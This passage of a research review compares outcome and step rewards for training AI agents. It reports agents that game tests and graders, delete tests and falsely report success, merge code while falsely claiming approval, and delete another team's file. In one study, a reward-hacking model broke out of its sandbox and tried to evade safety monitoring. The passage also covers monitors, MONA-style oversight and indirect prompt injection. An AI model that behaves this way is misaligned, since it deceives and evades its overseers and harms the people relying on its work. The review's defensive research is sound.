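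The team trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 other tasks for 50 updates, then ran it 20 times on each test task. Li and colleagues report the average success rate. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), Microsoft's post about the training, gives the number of tasks the model solved every time. The last row comes from *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a Korean developer community's summary of Microsoft's results.

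| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

In a task similar to the flight example, a traveler wants to move from a suite to a cheaper room, but company policy requires a manager's approval first. The model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts before training, but left the booking and payments alone in all 20 afterward. Here the model learned to follow a procedure from a final check because breaking the procedure changed the database in a way the check could detect.

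Training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. The number of tasks it solved at least once fell slightly, by seven, which may be due to chance. The training method helps explain this pattern. Li and colleagues first ran the untrained model on candidate tasks and dropped those it almost always failed or almost always passed. During training, they also replaced groups of eight attempts that all had the same result. These steps kept the final reward informative without any step scores, but they required tasks of suitable difficulty.

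Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, succeeded less often before training. Training raised its average score from 5.65% to 13.33%, with most of the gain in retail, where it already succeeded 19.9% of the time and improved by 22 points. In banking and consulting, where it started at about 1% and 2%, it improved by about one point.

It is also unclear how far the gains would carry over to new kinds of work. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's post on the training code describes the benchmark as outside the training distribution, but the code's documentation lists the test tasks as coming from the same workflow domains as the training tasks. Li and colleagues' results show that a final check can be enough for a large improvement. They did not train a version with step rewards, so the results don't show whether step rewards would have helped further.

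### Finer scores without step credit

A developer can make the final check more informative without scoring any steps. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this at Tencent for a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a Linux terminal, sometimes making more than 300 tool calls. At the end of each task, a program tests several conditions, and the agent's reward depends on how many hold, so it can get partial credit for an unfinished task.

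On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, this training raised the success rate from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward never improved on its starting model. The difference may come from the reward, but the two runs also used different tasks and starting models.

Yang and colleagues reward the agent once, at the end of the attempt, so what they call a "dense process reward" is a form of outcome supervision under the definitions used here. A value model then spreads the credit over the attempt. Two other ways of shaping the reward failed.

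Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, ran a more controlled comparison in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K word problems with five mixtures of two rewards. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing too many steps. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer. All other training settings were the same.

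| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |

The process reward alone beat the outcome reward by 10 points. However, it used the reference solutions' intermediate steps, which the outcome reward ignored, and it usually covered the final answer too, because the last of those steps usually gives it. GRPO also received the process reward as a single score for the whole solution, so it still gave good and bad steps the same credit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that partial credit helps than that step-level credit does.

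A small process weight did worse than none, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. Random variation between runs is another possible explanation.

The model trained only on process rewards also wrote worse solutions, although the abstract reports better ones. On 45 sampled questions, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome-only training and 60% for a mix of the two rewards with a process weight of 0.9. Rewarding each matching calculation apparently encouraged long, repetitive solutions, and a small reward for the answer was enough to limit this.

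### How large are the gains from step rewards?

The next table compares methods described in earlier sections with outcome-only baselines. Baselines are success or accuracy rates in percent, and gains are in percentage points. Where a study used several models or tasks, the table gives the result for one of them.

| Method | Model size | Environment | Outcome-only baseline | Gain | Extra information | Matched compute? |
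|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Process Rewards | 4B | Sokoban | 12.2 | +16.2 | A solver | No |
| GiGPO | 7B | ALFWorld | 77.6 | +12.6 | None, but states must recur | Nearly |
| Choudhury's AgentPRM | 3B | ALFWorld | None | – | None | – |
| The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues | 3B | WebShop, search only | 57.0 | +19.0 | None | Same search size |
| ProVer | 4B | Average of three | 59.8 | +4.6 | A judge and restored states | Same number of attempts |
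| DM-PRM | 1.5B | ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7 | +29.2 | A commercial judge and a tailored question | Nearly |
| Tool-call Reward Model | 7B | Search questions | 46.9 | +1.7 | Labels from DeepSeek-R1 | Unclear |
| FactAgent | 7B | Search questions | 43.2 | +8.0 | Facts extracted from results | Nearly |
| ADMIRE | 7B | AndroidWorld | 39.7 | +4.3 | Milestones from GPT-4o | Unclear |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | 14B | SWE-bench Verified | 36.7 | +5.0 | Restored repositories | Yes |

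Step rewards bring the largest gains in puzzles, simulated households and a simulated shop, where states often recur, a solver may exist, or the text shows whether an action worked. Counterfactual Rollout Replay has the most realistic test with matched compute, and its 5-point gain is useful but much smaller. ProVer's gain is similar.

**Rare success** is the clearest reason to expect step rewards to help, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Two of the largest gains, on Sokoban and with DM-PRM, came from training policies that often failed every attempt at a task. But step credit can also help when success is common, since GiGPO gained 12.6 points over a baseline that already succeeded 77.6% of the time.

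**Smaller models** seem to benefit slightly more from step rewards. GiGPO's gain on ALFWorld and ProVer's average gain were each about a point larger with the smaller of two models, while ADMIRE's gain was the same at both sizes. No model in the table has more than 14 billion parameters, and the larger ThinkingBox and T1 models improved without step rewards, so it's hard to tell from this evidence how much step rewards would help a frontier model.

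Step rewards could help more on long tasks, because one final result has to cover more actions. The table can't isolate this effect, because task length changes along with the environment and the method. T1 shows that an agent can learn from tasks with hundreds of tool calls using only a final reward. A direct test would vary the length of otherwise similar tasks and compare the two kinds of reward at each length.

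### What else could explain the gains?

Many of these methods give the learner information that the outcome-only baseline never receives, such as a solver's winning strategy. A fair comparison would let the baseline use it too. DM-PRM's lead of 29.2 points over GRPO shrinks to 6.3 against GiGPO, which needs no outside judge. Using final results better therefore gives most of DM-PRM's advantage over GRPO on this test.

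Outcome-only baselines may also lack ordinary training improvements. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares detailed rewards with a binary reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The runs with detailed rewards replaced groups whose attempts all scored the same, while the binary run kept them. This was deliberate, to show how binary rewards stall, but it changed both the reward and the handling of these groups. The ThinkingBox team replaced such groups while training with a binary reward and made good progress.

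The most informative experiment would therefore give both versions the same tasks, computing time and replacement rule. It would also include a version with partial credit at the end, as in T1, and compare it with the step-reward version to show what judging individual steps adds. No comparison in the table includes all these controls.

### What developers have disclosed

Published training recipes show no consensus. DeepSeek rejected process reward models (PRMs) for R1, Microsoft trained its ThinkingBox agents on a binary final result, and Tencent rewarded T1 for the number of conditions met at the end.

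NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking* describes a recipe that trains coding agents on single steps first and then on complete tasks. The recipe is adapted from the one for the company's Nemotron 3 Super model. The single-step stage needs some way to score an action before the task is finished, so it presumably uses a form of step reward. This order suggests that NVIDIA treats single-step training as preparation for training on complete tasks rather than a replacement for it.

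These recipes come from companies that publish models or training code. They don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reward individual steps when training their commercial agents.

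## How can grounded signals be gamed, and what do they miss?

When software computes a reward from the environment, persuasive writing alone doesn't raise it, but an agent can often raise it without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require intent, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the reward, including shortcuts the agent first takes by chance.

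### Four kinds of failure

| Signal | How the reward can rise without progress | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | The agent changes the tests, or writes code that handles only the tested inputs | A function that recognizes only the prime numbers in the tests |
| Tool-call records | The agent makes calls that earn credit but that it doesn't need | Looking up the same booking by name and then by number |
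| Milestones | The agent produces the outward sign of an intermediate result | An empty file with the expected name |
| Tool results | A third party plants false content in something the agent reads | A web page with a made-up refund policy |

When a simple rule rewarded any new action that had an effect, Fan and colleagues saw an agent make useless moves to earn the reward. Milestones are easy to fake if the check uses a description of the action, as ADMIRE's does, instead of the resulting state.

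A corrupted tool result differs from the other failures because the agent may be acting honestly. Suppose the airline's agent reads the made-up policy and tells the customer a refund is due. The tool-call record accurately shows what the page contained, so a program that compares the agent's claim with the record gives the step full marks, although the claim is false. To catch the error, the program would have to check the claim against a source outsiders can't edit, such as the airline's own policy file. Planted content can also include instructions to the agent, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

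### Tasks that no agent can pass honestly

Reward hacking is hard to count because a run that passes the tests by cheating looks like a success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the cheating detectable by changing the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. For example, the description asks for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The agent has instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass means that it cheated.

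Each task has two versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different result for the same input. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any altered tests that the official fix or the unmodified program could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures.

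GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was more common on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complex program even to cheat on it.

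The agents cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, changing how the program compares values, or making it return different outputs for the same input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests (over 79% of their cheats), while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. A defense that protects only the test files would therefore work much better on some models than on others.

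These rates count only cheats that succeeded, and an agent may be more likely to cheat on a task it can't otherwise pass. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead takes an existing set of terminal tasks and adds loopholes whose use a program can detect.

### How often do current models cheat?

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

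Among the 20 models tested, the cheating rate ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same company can differ widely. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The order among the models with the lowest rates is less certain, since a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. The tracker also doesn't show why the rates differ, because the models differ in much more than their training rewards.

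Cheating rates can be much higher when an honest solution is difficult. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the exercise without cheating only 26.1% of the time. A reward for passing would therefore have reinforced cheating in more than a third of the passing runs.

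Serious cases seem to be rarer in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert and reported the work as complete.

### Does cheating in training spread?

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers leave loopholes in place. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew agents could exploit. The model was meant to approximate a real training run without the considerable effort Anthropic normally puts into preventing and detecting such exploits.

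The model learned to exploit the training tasks and then did worse things elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks in those tests. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it tried to evade safety monitoring to cheat.

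However, the trained model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a harmful way to score highly. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. This suggests that the model had learned to pursue the reward for the current task rather than to do harm in general. Ordinary behavioral tests could therefore easily miss the problem.

The experiment used one deliberately exploitable training set, and Qi and colleagues conclude only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents. They didn't compare step rewards with outcome rewards. Step rewards could reduce the risk by giving credit for honest partial work, or increase it by adding more checks to exploit.

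### Defenses and their costs

ImpossibleBench provides some of the clearest measurements of what reduces cheating. The figures below are the percentage of conflicting tasks on which agents cheated successfully.

| Change | Agent and tasks | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92 | 1 |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66 | 54 |
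| An option to stop and report a faulty task | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54 | 9 |
| An option to stop and report a faulty task | o3, SWE-bench | 49 | 12 |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 38 | 33 |

Success on the original tasks fell slightly when models had the option to stop, and the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the OpenAI models. Allowing only one submission lowered the honest pass rate from 83% to 80%. In the study by Kouremetis, the harshest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one.

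All these figures come from models that had already been trained. During training, an instruction not to cheat doesn't change how the reward is calculated, so a policy that cheats and passes the checks still gets the reward. Developers therefore also need to make the reward harder to exploit.

**Records that the agent can't write to**, such as logs on a separate machine, prevent direct tampering. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed a scorer would check them.

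Read-only tests do something similar for code. Zhong and colleagues found that they preserved honest performance and worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. They did not stop models from writing special cases to pass the tests. They also don't suit jobs like the one in Zhang's example, where the agent has to update the tests.

Agents that can read each other's logs may also copy cheats from them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without seeing another agent cheat. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Removing cheats from a shared record of past attempts is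 therefore safer than marking them as failures.

Hiding the tests brought successful cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. It probably protects less during training, when a policy may attempt the same task many times. If a special case happens to satisfy a hidden test, the reward reinforces it. Rewards after every edit reveal even more about what passes the test. Developers can reduce this risk by changing the hidden tests regularly or keeping some out of the reward, though they then have to write more tests.

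**Recomputing the result** means that the grading software runs the original tests or reads the database itself instead of accepting a score that the agent could have altered. This takes little work for a booking but a lot for a long computation, and it can't expose every kind of cheating. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark for agents that train machine-learning models, with software that tracks changes to the code and logs every file the agent opens. If an agent changes how the program calculates its score, recomputing the score reveals it. If the agent trains its model on the data reserved for testing, the recomputed score is just as high because the model has already seen the answers, but the file log shows that the agent opened that data.

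Combining several independent signals can catch cheats that a single signal would miss. Suppose two checks each miss 40% of cheats. If their errors are independent, both miss the same cheat only 16% of the time, but if they tend to miss the same kinds of cheats, the figure can be as high as 40%. The second check can also add false alarms. If each check flags 5% of honest runs, the two together flag up to 10%.

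Adding a signal doesn't always help much. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating on programming problems and found that an LLM judge was highly effective in clear cases, while held-out tests added very little. On ImpossibleBench, LLM monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the short LiveCodeBench tasks but 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, depending on the monitor and the version of the tasks. A judge that works well on single files may therefore be a poor second signal for a large project.

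**Human audits** can find kinds of cheating that nobody wrote a check for. People are too slow to review every training run, so developers can audit a random sample. If 2% of runs contain a serious fault, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty run (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The auditor must still recognize the fault to catch it.

People can also check an automated monitor. NIST, the US standards agency, had reviewers confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript-review tool reported. UK AISI tested its monitor on cases that people had found by hand. Both warn that their tools may miss cases, so their published rates are best read as minimums.

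### What an honest signal still misses

Even if nobody tampers with a signal, it covers only part of what a developer cares about.

Grounded signals often can't establish an agent's intent. In one impossible task, an agent had to stop a database program from using outdated setting names, but a faulty test demanded the outdated value. The agent kept preferring the old names and said this was for backward compatibility, so that older code would still work. A monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Reading the agent's reasoning often helps. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, but many of those rationales presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

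A check misses side effects it doesn't test for. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Under a reward for free space, this would have earned the maximum score. A developer can add a check that other teams' files still exist, but has to anticipate that harm first.

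Policy compliance is easiest to check when breaking a rule changes the data. In the ThinkingBox hotel task, a booking changed without approval showed up in the database. Compliance is harder to check when a rule concerns who agreed to what. Zhang found agents that merged code into a project's main version without authorization and falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Tests could miss this violation because the merged code could pass all of them. A program can check for approval if the reviewer records it in a system that the agent can't edit, but it can't easily judge whether a customer's "I suppose so" was informed consent.

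Scientific analysis is harder still, because a correct calculation can lead to a wrong conclusion. In an invented trial, 100 patients receive a drug and 100 receive a placebo. In the drug group, 40 patients feel worse and drop out, and 42 of the remaining 60 improve. In the placebo group, nobody drops out and 50 improve. An agent writes a program that removes patients with missing results, as many statistics packages do by default. The program calculates improvement rates of 70% and 50%, and a standard significance test gives a *p*-value of about 0.01, so the agent reports that the drug works.

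The program runs without errors, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same numbers. But if none of the 40 dropouts improved, the real rate in the drug group is 42%, which is worse than the placebo. The error is assuming that patients dropped out for reasons unrelated to the drug. A developer could test the agent on simulated trials where the right conclusion is known, including some with this kind of dropout. This would catch mistakes the developer anticipated, but someone who understands the subject has to question the method to find others.

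### The safety argument for process supervision

Some early advocates of process supervision hoped to avoid reward hacking by not rewarding outcomes at all. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case at Ought, a research organization whose *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts systems that developers optimize for how well they work with systems whose individual steps people can understand and judge. Its main example is a literature review on whether someone should take iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, finds studies, checks whether each was a randomized trial, and combines the good ones. People can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements help.

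Ought favors process supervision because it works for tasks whose outcomes take years to arrive and leaves no outcome measure for a system to game. But *The spectrum* predicts constant pressure toward outcome-based training, because training the whole system on a final metric almost always improves that metric.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) suggests that the method could be both "more performant and more aligned than outcome supervision", but adds that nobody knew whether the results would extend beyond mathematics.

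Much of the later work on agents drops the condition that the safety argument depends on. Monte Carlo continuations, both methods called AgentPRM, and ProVer all judge a step by whether the agent later succeeds. Their step scores spread an outcome reward over individual steps, so any flaw in the outcome measure also affects the scores.

For example, suppose the airline counts a conversation as a success if the customer gives it five stars. The success rate is 3 of 8 for continuations that start just before the agent's false promise of a refund and 7 of 8 for those that start just after it, because customers won't discover for weeks that no refund is coming. The promise gets a step credit of 7/8 − 3/8 = +0.5, so training on this credit teaches the agent to deceive customers. A human supervisor who compared the promise with the refund policy would have rejected it.

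Step labels that ignore outcomes don't remove the pressure to game rewards if training also credits each step with the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the agent then learns a process that looks good at each step and also achieves a high final reward, including through strategies that nobody recognizes as harmful.

### MONA: approval without outcomes

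MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, addresses both problems. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the immediate reward plus all later ones. MONA maximizes only

*r*ₜ + approvalₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the immediate reward and approvalₜ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, but the training algorithm doesn't. The agent can still learn long plans, provided that the overseer can see why each step makes sense. *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats MONA as a newer name for the idea that Stuhlmüller and Byun had promoted.

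In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of these tests it passed.

This leaves a two-step loophole. If the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, the agent can first write ten correct tests that all use triangles with two equal sides, then write a program that always answers "yes" and so passes all ten. Neither step earns the full reward alone, because the tests only help the agent once it writes the program.

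Agents with ordinary training learned to write such easy tests. They earned high rewards but did badly on separate tests that covered the problem properly. MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues scored both groups in the same way and repeated the training ten times for each. The only difference was that MONA did not pass the program's reward back to the test-writing step, so training did not reward tests for making the next step easier. The set-up is somewhat artificial because the researchers had to prompt the model to program badly at first so that training had something to improve.

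The MONA paper also tests approval that comes from outcomes, using a simulated loan task. The agent rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan. In the biased data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the agent to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten application, but MONA did not.

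The team then replaced the overseer's approval with the result a frozen model got when it completed the task from the agent's summary. The hidden hints returned, even though training still optimized one step at a time. Monte Carlo step labels are computed in essentially the same way, so the experiment is direct evidence that they can bring back the pressure that process supervision was supposed to remove.

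### What MONA costs

MONA gives up reward by design, since an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They show that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. If the overseer's approval equals the value an expert would get by continuing from that point, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

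MONA doesn't stop single-step exploits. In the test-writing experiment, an agent could still write a program that only lists the expected answers. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The paper advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because better monitoring was considered sufficient for them. Its experiments used two-step language tasks and a toy grid world, so they don't show how much the method would reduce the performance of an agent that makes dozens of tool calls.

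Grounded records could make the overseer's job easier without breaking MONA's rule that approval must not depend on what the action turns out to cause. Approval can still depend on everything known beforehand. When the airline's agent proposes to cancel the flight, the overseer could see the purchase date in the booking lookup, the 24-hour rule in the policy, and that the customer has not accepted the loss in any message. That is enough to reject the cancellation before it happens. If the agent cancels anyway, the overseer can use the changed database as evidence when judging its next action.

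PRO-CUA's scorer, which judges web actions before the agent takes them, comes close to this arrangement but can miss facts from earlier pages. Giving such a scorer the complete tool-call record would be a simple way to test how much having the facts improves an overseer's judgment.
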